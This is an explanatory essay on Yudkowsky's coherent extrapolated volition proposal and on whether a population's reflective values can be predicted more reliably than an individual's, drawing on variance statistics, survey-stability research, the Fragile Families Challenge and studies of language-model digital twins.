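# Predicting the values of humanity and of individuals in extrapolated-volition designs

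## What did the 2004 proposal claim about predicting humanity's values?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, set it out in May 2004 for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the proposal, the machine works out what human beings would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, rather than following a list of values written into it. It acts where their answers agree. The machine has to predict those answers because the better-informed people do not exist and so cannot be asked.

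In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted an alternative to programmers deciding moral questions for everyone else. He thought they would get many of them wrong, and wrote that if he listed ten inalienable rights himself, at least three would be mistakes. The essay describes a goal but contains no algorithm, leaving the engineering for later. Most of its discussion of predictive accuracy is in a list of questions and answers at the end, and those answers are conjectures about what a working system might manage.

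### Volition and its extrapolation

Yudkowsky introduced volition with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a sense he wants box B, since he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense Fred's volition. Extrapolation means predicting that volition from facts about Fred as he is now.

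Here the prediction is trivial. Yudkowsky then made prediction hard by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asking what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. Yet even today's Fred would not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Fred's predictability therefore depends heavily on the question, and much of the later argument about populations relies on this.

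Four phrases in the essay describe how the imagined person differs from the real one.

- "Knew more" covers the diamond: supply the missing fact and see what changes.
- "Thought faster" covers plans that a person would drop after more thought. Yudkowsky's example is someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana, who would find a much simpler one after another week. He stretched the phrase to include thinking better as well as quicker.
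- "Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would disown. Fred means to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky left the killing out of Fred's volition.
- "Had grown up farther together" covers the influence people have on one another. The person to predict is not someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell.

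The later steps of the extrapolation are harder to check than the earlier ones. Telling Fred where the diamond is requires no theory of Fred, but removing his hatred requires a theory of which parts of him count as his better self. Yudkowsky's answer is that Fred's own wishes about himself should decide this. Extrapolating how people would have grown up together requires a model of a whole society in conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world, but said that individual volition is no easier.

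He also named three ways an extrapolation can go badly, though he called the terms ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, where several outcomes are probable. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, a forecaster can get that probability right and still be unable to tell whether the person will want one. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered it but complain if not offered it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person agrees as soon as they hear the explanation. At medium distance, they need long education and argument before the conclusion looks obvious. At long distance, they find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

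"Coherent", the remaining word in the name, refers to strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions with no strong disagreement against it. In a remark that the forum LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep options open elsewhere. He rejected the reading that the name promises people's wishes will turn out to agree.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

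The programmers would install an "initial dynamic", Yudkowsky's term for the first procedure for working out what humanity wants. It would mainly be used to determine what humanity's extrapolated volition would choose to replace it with. This successor process could be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution, or something other than an AI.

This lowers the standard for the programmers, who need only a satisfactory starting point because the system can find the best one afterwards. But Yudkowsky thought the initial dynamic must still work well enough "to answer extremely complex questions", and designing its own successor is surely one of them. The more the proposal relies on the successor to repair early mistakes, the more it matters that the initial dynamic gets one very difficult prediction roughly right.

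Two days after drafting the essay, he concluded that he had mixed up two purposes, choosing a first procedure and describing a pleasant world (his "Nice Place to Live"). He declared the essay "already obsolete" and moved his rules about how much action a given level of agreement should permit into the description of the pleasant world. He left the older text in place to show that the issues were open, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

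Yudkowsky (2004) clarified what the prediction is for in a message to the SL4 mailing list the next month, *Collective Volition*, whose title is an earlier name for the same idea. The AI would treat its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than consult humanity's volition as data and then pursue its own goal of satisfying it. An error in the approximation would therefore carry directly into the decision.

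### When a model of a person might be a person

The proposal settles for an approximation, despite the machine's power, partly for a moral reason. Question 5 in the essay's list is what happens if nobody can model people without simulating them in such detail that the simulation is itself a person. A machine that ran such simulations would be creating people to get an answer out of them, and presumably deleting them afterwards.

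Yudkowsky spelled out the worry in *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008), when he compared predicting people to predicting planets. Astronomers predicted Uranus's motion very accurately once they tracked a simplified version of the planet from moment to moment, and they found Neptune from the remaining discrepancies. The most accurate model of a human being may likewise be a simplified human, run from moment to moment. Such a model would answer yes if asked whether it is conscious, for much the same reason that the original does. A machine searching for the best model might try and discard millions or trillions of them.

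In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows whether using probabilities in place of exact details would keep a model from containing a person. A quantity marked "abstract" is still part of a working computation, and the whole computation might still be sentient. He wanted a "nonperson predicate", a test that clears a program only if the program is definitely not a person, but he had no useful example of one. The test could fail to clear any number of harmless programs, as long as it never cleared a person.

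*Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his later work on AI alignment, takes its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's own computations. The article extends this worry to the sort of model that CEV would use, because even an efficient model of a spread of possibilities for one human might contain enough person-like computation to matter morally. It warns against tolerating such models even temporarily, until the initial dynamic designs a successor that avoids them, because a fast machine could run so many in that time. Asking an AI to predict what people would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought is also likely to create persons before the question is answered.

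A commenter under the article found this overstated, arguing that an AI with even a primitive grasp of Yudkowsky's views could tell that he would object to a literal simulation of himself, and could ask a human about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky answered that any imperfect definition of a person would leave gaps, and that a machine searching for the best permitted predictor would be unusually likely to land in one. The commenter's suggestion looks workable for obvious cases, but it helps less with a system whose task is to predict people well, because the search for better predictors constantly pushes that system towards the gaps.

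### What the answer to question 5 claims

In 2004, Yudkowsky observed that people can imagine and extrapolate one another, at least roughly, without creating a person. He also noted that prediction can't be perfect, because quantum events would send a person and a simulation of them down different paths. He therefore proposed predicting abstract properties of the outcome with reasonably high confidence, and leaving options open where the extrapolations fail to converge.

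"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" suggested that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately the machine can predict individuals, while leaving humanity's CEV tractable. It might be possible to predict some coherent volitions of a whole planet's population with much greater statistical reliability than one person's. For example, an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that, in the perfect extrapolation it approximates, between 78% and 82% of the population would agree with a certain proposition. That might be enough for writing the successor process, and for making the world a decent place until people were ready to vote directly.

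The two kinds of percentage are easy to run together. If $p$ is the population share (the fraction of people who would accept the proposition) in the perfect extrapolation, the statement is

$$P(0.78 \le p \le 0.82) = 0.99.$$

The figures inside the brackets are shares of humanity, and the 99% is the forecaster's confidence. In the world of six billion that Yudkowsky was writing about, the interval runs from 4.68 billion people to 4.92 billion, a range of 240 million. It does not identify which people would agree. Someone who knew only that 80% would agree, and guessed "agrees" for everyone, would be wrong about one person in five. Yudkowsky did not derive these numbers but used them to show the form that an answer might take.

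Yudkowsky's answer to question 10, about how detailed the extrapolation has to be, gives more of the reasoning. The target is a population's volition, not any one person's. He did describe the ideal in terms of individual minds. In his answer to question 1, he imagined giving someone new knowledge, having them sit and think for a year, or watching their opinions over fifty years of growing up. But he was defining the right answer, and a method for estimating it need not retrace those steps, just as a pollster can forecast an election without seeing every ballot. He thought many individual details might only add to spread, or might never agree with other people's details strongly enough to affect the outcome. He also wondered whether very crude models of present-day people, built from very little information, might get some aspects right.

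He could be this relaxed because he was asking for so little. He guessed that people would want the machine to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation, a limited set of measures on which their possible volitions mostly agree, and to leave the rest of the future to them. For that purpose, the machine looks for something good enough across the range of possibilities. He openly acknowledged that the result may not match any individual's best decision, or even the best collective vote of a real humanity that had grown up.

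The two answers are not quite consistent. In the illustration in question 5, the perfect extrapolation has a single population share that lies somewhere in the interval. In question 10, Yudkowsky wrote that the output is a spread-out range of possibilities and that no definite answer may exist even in principle. If the ideal result is a range, a forecaster has to specify what the 99% refers to, such as the average share across possible outcomes or the share in nearly all of them. The average can lie within a narrow interval even when individual outcomes fall far outside it.

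### The hedges, and three separate claims

Yudkowsky used "might" throughout the passage and named ways the idea could fail. Enough spread would rule out CEV as a solution, because nobody could then speak of what humanity wanted, even for the purpose of first aid. The restriction to non-sentient models might introduce systematic biases, stop the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient. He had no answer to this problem and told readers to ask again in a year. Systematic bias is the bigger difficulty for his statistical point, because adding more people does not help if leaving something out of every model pushes all the predictions the same way.

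In answer to question 9, he also accepted that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the system must not force an answer. Elsewhere he required a young AI facing too much chaos either to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down.

The short passage in question 5 contains three claims, and they need different kinds of support.

1. Populations are more predictable than persons, at least on some questions. Statistics and survey evidence bear on this directly where the question is what people think today. They bear on it much less directly where it is what people would think after reflection.
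2. The forecaster can state its uncertainty, and the statement deserves belief. Claims made with 99% confidence should be right 99% of the time, a property called calibration. Checking it normally means comparing forecasts with results, and nobody can observe a perfect extrapolation.
3. An approximate answer is good enough for choosing the successor process. This depends on how finely the successor's design turns on the answer, and on what a given level of agreement entitles anyone to do.

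Any of these could be true without the others. A forecast might be far more precise for a population than for a person and still be wrong. It might be accurate and state its uncertainty correctly, yet concern a proposition too vague to settle any part of the successor's design. Whether a forecast entitles anyone to act on it is a separate question. Yudkowsky wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans extrapolate too unreliably and have too strong an urge to meddle. He thought that different precautions applied to machines, but that exemption needs its own argument, and better prediction can supply only part of it.

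### Yudkowsky's later view

Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says a CEV-based superintelligence would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of them would *predictably* want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. This short definition omits the 2004 condition that people had grown up together, which makes the target look a little more like a sum of separate minds than it did then.

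The response to failure has also changed. The AI should still ignore areas where volitions disagree. But if they seem to disagree about everything, Arbital treats this as a sign that the programmers probably picked a silly way of construing volition. That is reasonable when a method can't even find a shared wish not to be destroyed. A finding of "no agreement" is therefore partly evidence against the method, not just evidence about humanity.

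The larger change is that the article presents CEV as unsuitable for a first attempt, though ideal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. It recommends limited tasks for the first advanced AI and suggests that a project's members might agree in advance to try CEV with their second. Yudkowsky and others last edited the LessWrong copy of the article on 19 August 2023. In a note added that year, he went further and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even with a long time to deliberate. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, last updated in May 2025, describes CEV as unworkable on a first try because the target is too strange and complicated to teach.

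These later objections mostly concern how to give a machine the right goal. They do little to support or refute the statistical suggestion of 2004, and they include no new estimate of how accurately anyone could predict a population's volition.

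## Why can a population's answer be easier to predict than a person's?

Yudkowsky wrote that a planet's population might be more predictable than one person, comparing the share of a population that agrees with a proposition to whether one person agrees. Suppose that everyone on Earth has an 80% chance of agreeing with some proposition after long reflection, and that a forecaster knows only this. A guess that any one person will agree is wrong one time in five, but the share who agree may be very close to 80%.

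If a forecaster gives each person in a population an 80% chance of answering yes, any one person's answer is still uncertain. But the forecaster can predict that roughly 80% of the population will answer yes, without learning anything more about anyone, provided that the individual surprises balance out. Insurers rely on this when they budget for next year's house fires without knowing whose house will burn.

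Predicting a population's answer instead of a person's helps most when individual answers are uncertain for reasons peculiar to each person. Yudkowsky thought it impossible to predict that a particular person will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now, but predicting how many people will get a haircut in Spokane that year is a much more ordinary task. The advantage is smaller when individual answers are already predictable. If nearly everyone would object to an AI that made them into paperclips, a guess about one person is almost always right, so predicting for a population adds little. If 80% of people would certainly agree, 20% would certainly refuse, and the forecaster can tell them apart, the individual predictions are perfect too.

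### The variance of a population share

For each person $i$ in a population of $N$, let $X_i$ be 1 if that person would agree in the perfect extrapolation and 0 otherwise. The forecaster gives person $i$ a probability $q_i$ of agreeing, so the error for that person is $e_i = X_i - q_i$. The forecast of the population share is the average of the $q_i$, and its error is the average of the individual errors, $\bar e$.

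Assume for now that the errors have an expected value of zero. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of one answer and $\rho$ for the average correlation between the errors for two different people. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of errors, including each error with itself, divided by $N^2$. Each of the $N$ errors contributes $\sigma^2$ when paired with itself, and each of the $N(N-1)$ pairings of different people contributes $\rho\sigma^2$ on average. So

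$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/N$, which approaches zero as the population grows. If they are even slightly correlated, the variance also includes the shared error, $\rho\sigma^2$, which stays the same however many people there are. The insurer can budget for many separate kitchen fires, but one earthquake can ruin it by damaging many houses at once.

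$\rho$ is the correlation between the forecaster's errors about different people, not between those people's opinions. Members of a church may agree about most things, but a forecaster who knows how its members answer has already allowed for that. A wrong theory of what reflection does to people makes the errors correlated because it produces the same mistake about everybody. Errors can also be correlated when people persuade one another, since a whole community may reach a view that the forecaster didn't expect.

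Pollsters get nearly independent errors by drawing people at random. A forecaster who predicts everyone from a single model has no such guarantee, so the mathematics of polling doesn't automatically apply.

### The interval from 78% to 82%

The 2004 essay gives the example of a 99% interval from 78% to 82%. With a share near 80%, the variance of one answer is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. A 99% interval on a normal distribution extends 2.576 standard errors on either side of the mean, so an interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points requires a standard error of 0.78 points.

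The mean of a simple random sample of $n$ people has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting that equal to the square of 0.0078 gives a sample of about 2,650. Yudkowsky's example therefore requires the precision of a good but not astonishing poll, one of about 2,650 randomly chosen people who had all finished reflecting and answered honestly.

With eight billion people and independent errors, the standard error would be about 0.0004 percentage points, or some 36,000 people, and the essay's interval would be more than a thousand times wider than necessary. With correlated errors, the interval holds only if $\rho\sigma^2$ is at most $0.0078^2$, so the correlation $\rho$ can be at most about 0.0004.

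Statisticians often express the damage as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision as the estimate in question. Here it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which for a very large population is close to $1/\rho$. The table shows what this does to a forecast for eight billion people.

| Average correlation between errors | Effective sample size | Standard error, in percentage points | 99% interval around 80% |
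|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 0.0004 | 79.999% to 80.001% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 79.0% to 81.0% |
| 0.0004 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 77.9% to 82.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 76.7% to 83.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.0 | 69.7% to 90.3% |

Population size hardly matters by comparison. At a correlation of 0.0004, the standard error is 0.80 points for the whole planet and 0.89 points for a town of 10,000. The size of the planet's population therefore gives almost no support to the suggestion that it is especially predictable.

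Ordinary ignorance can produce a correlation larger than 0.0004 between the errors in predicting different people. Suppose a forecaster has two theories of how people would reason about some question and thinks they are equally likely. One implies that 75% of people would end up agreeing, and the other implies 85%. The forecaster should then give each individual an 80% chance of agreeing. But the share of the population that agrees will be either 75% or 85%, so an interval from 78% to 82% would be certain to miss it. The correlation between the errors for any two people is only 0.016, too small to notice by studying pairs of people, but it reduces the effective sample from eight billion people to 64.

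Geography can have the same effect. Suppose the forecaster's errors are independent between countries but correlate at 0.1 within each country, perhaps because the forecaster partly misunderstands its culture. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so two people picked at random will both be Indian or both be Chinese more than 5% of the time. Those two countries alone bring the average correlation above 0.005, more than ten times the limit.

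The essay is right that individual quirks cancel out in a total, but the forecaster still has to predict the average to within two points. That depends on having a good theory of people in general, which a larger population does not supply.

### Do individual errors cancel in surveys?

Nobody can check whether individual errors cancel among people who have finished reflecting. But political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether they cancel in ordinary opinion surveys, which provide actual answers to study.

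The political scientist Philip Converse started the argument in 1964 with an analysis of a panel of American voters. Interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if they had flipped coins. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that the figure for members of Congress would be about eighteen in twenty.

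People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third about as well as their second-interview answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the first answers should have predicted the third less well. Converse concluded that most of the changes in people's answers were random. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people have completely stable opinions and everyone else answers at random. He estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that question. The model fitted the other questions less well. Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote his conclusion that large portions of an electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that had divided political elites for years.

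For someone predicting a total, random answers sound harmless. The overall percentages in Converse's panel hardly moved between interviews, so the many individual switches must have nearly balanced. But on a yes-or-no question random answers balance at 50%, which may be nowhere near the share among people who have an opinion. Suppose that 20% of a population have settled views, that 80% of those people are in favour, and that everyone else flips a coin. Pollsters will find

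$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.5=0.56,$$

or 56% in favour, and they will find it again every time they ask. That share is extremely predictable, but it's a poor guide to what people think.

A milder version of this problem also biases the result. Suppose everyone has a real opinion, 80% are in favour, and one answer in ten is recorded wrongly by accident. The measured share is then $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$, or 74%, which is well outside the interval from 78% to 82%. The accidents are independent and equally likely for supporters and opponents, but they affect more supporters because there are more of them. The variance formula assumes errors with an expected value of zero, which these accidents have only if the true share is 50%.

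An analyst who knows the accident rate can correct for it. In this example, it would be enough to know that the rate is between 7% and 12%. But the correction requires that people have opinions to misreport, and Converse's critics and defenders went on to dispute whether they do.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, modeled how people answer surveys when the wording and response categories are vague. He estimated how much vagueness there was, applied the estimates to Converse's study, and found that nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers came from the questions. On this account, people had fairly stable attitudes that interviewers measured badly.

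Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reached a similar conclusion by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Chance influences on a person's separate answers partly cancel in the average, much as they do across people in a population. For example, if ten questions measure the same stable attitude with independent noise, and answers to each question two years apart correlate at only 0.4, the ten-question averages will correlate at 0.87. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that measured stability rose steadily as they added questions and could approach that of party loyalty, which Converse had found to be much more stable than opinions on issues.

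This makes the contrast between persons and populations less sharp than it appears from Converse's figures. Someone's general leanings are much easier to predict than their answer to one question on one occasion. If a machine extrapolating volition needed only the leanings, it might do better with individuals than the essay assumes in question 5.

Later work has not settled the argument. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static stability and evolving constraint*, analysed American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a method that separates people's preferences from quirks of measurement, and found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods. But Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found much instability even after correcting for measurement error. The more recent *Who's to blame for survey instability* treats the question as open and points to the same dispute in research on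 religiosity and attitudes to immigration.

*Decomposing public opinion variation into ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) attributes about one-seventh of the variation in people's answers on prominent American political issues, on average, to a single ideological dimension, three-sevenths to individuals' idiosyncratic preferences, and three-sevenths to unstable responses. A forecaster who knew exactly where someone stood ideologically could therefore explain about 14% of the variation, rising to about 57% if the forecaster knew all of the person's settled views. The proportions differ a lot between types of issue, but they fit the argument in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2025), based on British panel surveys, that many people hold meaningful opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict.

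Idiosyncratic opinions fit the essay's argument because they are hard to guess for one person but average out over a population if they are uncorrelated across people. Unstable responses may or may not average out, depending on what causes them. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have conflicting views on most issues and answer from whatever consideration comes to mind at that moment. The population's answer stays stable if different considerations come to mind for different people. But if the week's news or the wording of the question brings the same consideration to everyone's mind, their answers shift together, and interviewing more people doesn't remove the shift.

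The dispute over Converse's claim probably matters less for extrapolated volition than for democracy. The extrapolation is supposed to supply the information that people lacked when they answered his survey questions at random, so a person can have a volition on a subject without having an opinion on it now. But if Converse was even partly right, many people's present answers are weak evidence of what they would want if they had that information.

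### When ignorance pushes in one direction

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best-known case for trusting collective opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical wording over about fifty years. Public opinion showed no statistically significant change on somewhat more than half of them. Where it did change, it usually moved modestly and tended to follow events in an understandable way. Page and Shapiro argued that the errors individuals make through ignorance and carelessness are mostly random, so they cancel out and leave a collective opinion more sensible than the typical citizen's.

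The stability of a population's totals is impressive, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument. Totals would also be stable if everyone answered by flipping a coin, or if everyone made the same mistake year after year.

Scott Althaus and Bryan Caplan argued for this second possibility. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Althaus used statistical estimates of what an informed public would say to show that the answers of people who know little about politics differ consistently, rather than randomly, from those of otherwise similar people who know more. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan used a 1996 survey in which about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists were asked the same questions about the economy. He reported that the public was consistently gloomier about the economy and more suspicious of markets and foreigners than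 the economists were. Most of the gap remained after he adjusted for income, job security and ideology. He took this as evidence that self-interest and politics did not explain the economists' answers.

A critic can fairly object to Caplan's account of who is right, because economists may have shared errors of their own and their opinions are a doubtful stand-in for what everyone would think with more knowledge. This objection is a weaker defense of the claim that individual errors cancel out across a population. If knowledge and opinion are correlated at all after adjusting for everything else, uninformed answers are not just informed answers plus noise.

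A small shared lean is enough to push the national share outside the essay's interval. Suppose half a population is poorly informed, and its answers are ten percentage points away from where they would be with better information. The national share is then off by five points, two and a half times the permitted error. A forecaster who knew the size and direction of the lean could subtract it, but one who knew only that leans of this size are common would be back to an effective sample of about 64 people.

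### The Fragile Families Challenge

Opinion surveys show how unreliable individual answers can be, but not how well a determined forecaster could do with a great deal of information about each person. The best test of that comes from life outcomes instead of opinions. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of families with a child born in a large American city around 2000.

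Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age 9. The variables came from interviews with parents, teachers and children, psychological tests, and visits to the home. The task was to predict six things when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the household faced
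- whether the child's main carer had been laid off
- whether that carer had taken part in job training

Contestants also saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept the rest back for scoring, so nobody could do well by tuning a model to the answers. In the end 160 teams made valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each entry with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2},$$

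where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average outcome among the families whose results the contestants had seen. A team that predicted that average for everyone would score 0, and a perfect team would score 1.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be if every family were given the same number. A simple model with four variables, three of which described the mother at the child's birth, did nearly as well as the winners and beat many entries.

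Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them into one forecast barely helped. The teams used quite different techniques but mostly failed on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes such as very high or very low grades. Agreement between different methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. This kind of error, shared by different forecasters looking at one family, is distinct from $\rho$, which concerns one forecaster's errors across many families.

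*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock et al., 2024) investigated why the predictions had gone wrong. The team carried out 114 interviews in 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse at school than the best model predicted. One boy, Charles, attended an online school. During the one term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. Bella had a settled childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the last of the predictive data had been collected. Hennessey had told the researchers at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, but it badly understated the conflict between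 them, which involved physical fights and calls to the police.

Lundberg and colleagues split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. For an outcome $Y$, a set of known facts $X$ and a prediction rule $\hat f$, they wrote

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[V(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E(Y\mid X))^2\big].$$

Irreducible error, $E[V(Y\mid X)]$, measures how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. No algorithm can reduce it without new facts about them. The rest of the prediction error is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction for people with a given description and their true average. Collecting more facts reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Even if all 12,942 variables were simple yes-or-no facts, there would be $2^{12942}$ possible descriptions of a child, far more than the number of people who have ever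 lived.

Averaging over many people affects irreducible error and learning error differently. Most of the irreducible error in the interviews came from circumstances particular to one child. Charles's basement, for example, had no effect on Bella's grades. Such error would largely disappear from an average over thousands of children, but the effects of a recession or a school closure would not, because they affect many children at once. Learning error comes from applying one rule to everybody. Some of it cancels, because a model may be too optimistic about one kind of child and too pessimistic about another. The rest is shared error, which is as large in an average over a billion children as in an average over a thousand.

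The contest also shows roughly how much more accurate an estimate of a group's average can be than a prediction for one child. If the 2,121 families in the training half were drawn at random from the same pool as the others, their average grade would estimate the pool's average with a standard error of about one forty-sixth of the standard deviation between children. The best model's typical error for a single child was about nine-tenths of that standard deviation, around forty times as large. Lundberg and colleagues make the general point that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when the individuals in it vary enormously.

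The average was so easy to get right because the contestants had the age-15 results for half the families, which already reflected anything that had affected all the families since age 9. Forecasting from age 9 without those results would have been harder, according to Salganik and colleagues. A forecaster of humanity's volition has no comparable results, because nobody has watched even a few thousand randomly chosen people think for fifty years. The forecaster has to get the average from a theory of what reflection does to people, and an error in that theory would affect the prediction for every person.

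## How well do current AI models predict individuals and populations?

Social scientists increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict how people will answer questions. They give a model a description of someone and ask it to answer as that person would. When the description is data about one real person, they call the result a digital twin. The real people can answer the same questions, so researchers can score the predictions, as the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge did. The studies all concern what people think and choose now, without further information or reflection.

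A good score can come from knowing what people in general say or from knowing how one person differs from them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two by splitting each answer into parts. They put answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, and $\bar z_i$ is the average human answer to that question, then

$$z_{pi}=\bar z_i+d_{pi},\qquad d_{pi}=s_{pi}+\varepsilon_{pi}.$$

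Here $d_{pi}$ is the person's deviation from the average, $s_{pi}$ is the stable part of that deviation, which would recur if the person answered again, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is noise. Suppose average support for a carbon tax is 55 and Maria answers 75, so her deviation is 20. If her answers would average 70 over many occasions, 15 points of the deviation are stable and 5 are noise. A model that predicts 55 for everyone predicts the population average correctly but none of Maria's deviation.

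### The shuffling test

Randomly shuffling a model's predictions for a question among the respondents tests whether the model can tell individuals apart. The shuffle keeps the distribution of predictions the same, so every conclusion about the population still holds, but it removes the information about who gives which answer. If the model's score hardly changes, the score was not measuring how well the model distinguishes between individuals.

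Ahn and colleagues ran this test on *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest study that compares digital twins with the people they represent. In it, 1,784 Americans and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The twins' predictions explained 4.44% of the variance in people's deviations (the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations). In 10,000 shuffles, they never explained more than 0.036%.

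The twins therefore contained information about individuals, but very little. Even after ideal rescaling, predictions that explain 4.44% of the variance would have a typical error only about 2% smaller than predicting the average for everyone.

Ahn and colleagues repeated the analysis, without the shuffling, on three other collections of answers. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, collected in four survey waves. SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments. The last collection comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey, and its predictions come from GPT-3, a much older model. The table compares each model's accuracy with the accuracy of predicting that each person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question.

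| Source of the answers | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average | Variance in deviations the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| ANES, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

A score of 100 means that every prediction matched the human answer. The scoring rules differ slightly between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

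The average was more accurate than the model all four times. It had an advantage, because it came from real answers to the question and the models had none. If nobody has asked the question before, the average isn't available and a model might still be useful. But the comparison shows that an accuracy of 75 is no evidence that a model can tell one person from another.

The relatively good ANES result also depends heavily on two questions, ideology and party identification, which are closely connected in American politics. GPT-3's predictions explained about 21% of the variation between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

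### Why published accuracy scores look high

Two well-known projects reported much more encouraging results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They reported that the resulting agents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025), who created Twin-2K-500, reported 88% for their twins on the same kind of measure.

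Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. This is a sensible allowance for human inconsistency, but a model can score high just by predicting the most common answer to each question. Suppose 90% of people would say yes to one question, 90% would say no to another, and people repeat their own answers 95% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority answer is right 90% of the time, so its relative accuracy is about 95%, even though it cannot identify who is in the minority.

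Ahn and colleagues found a similar result when they reconstructed the original scoring of Twin-2K-500. The AI twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy of people's own repeated answers, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%.

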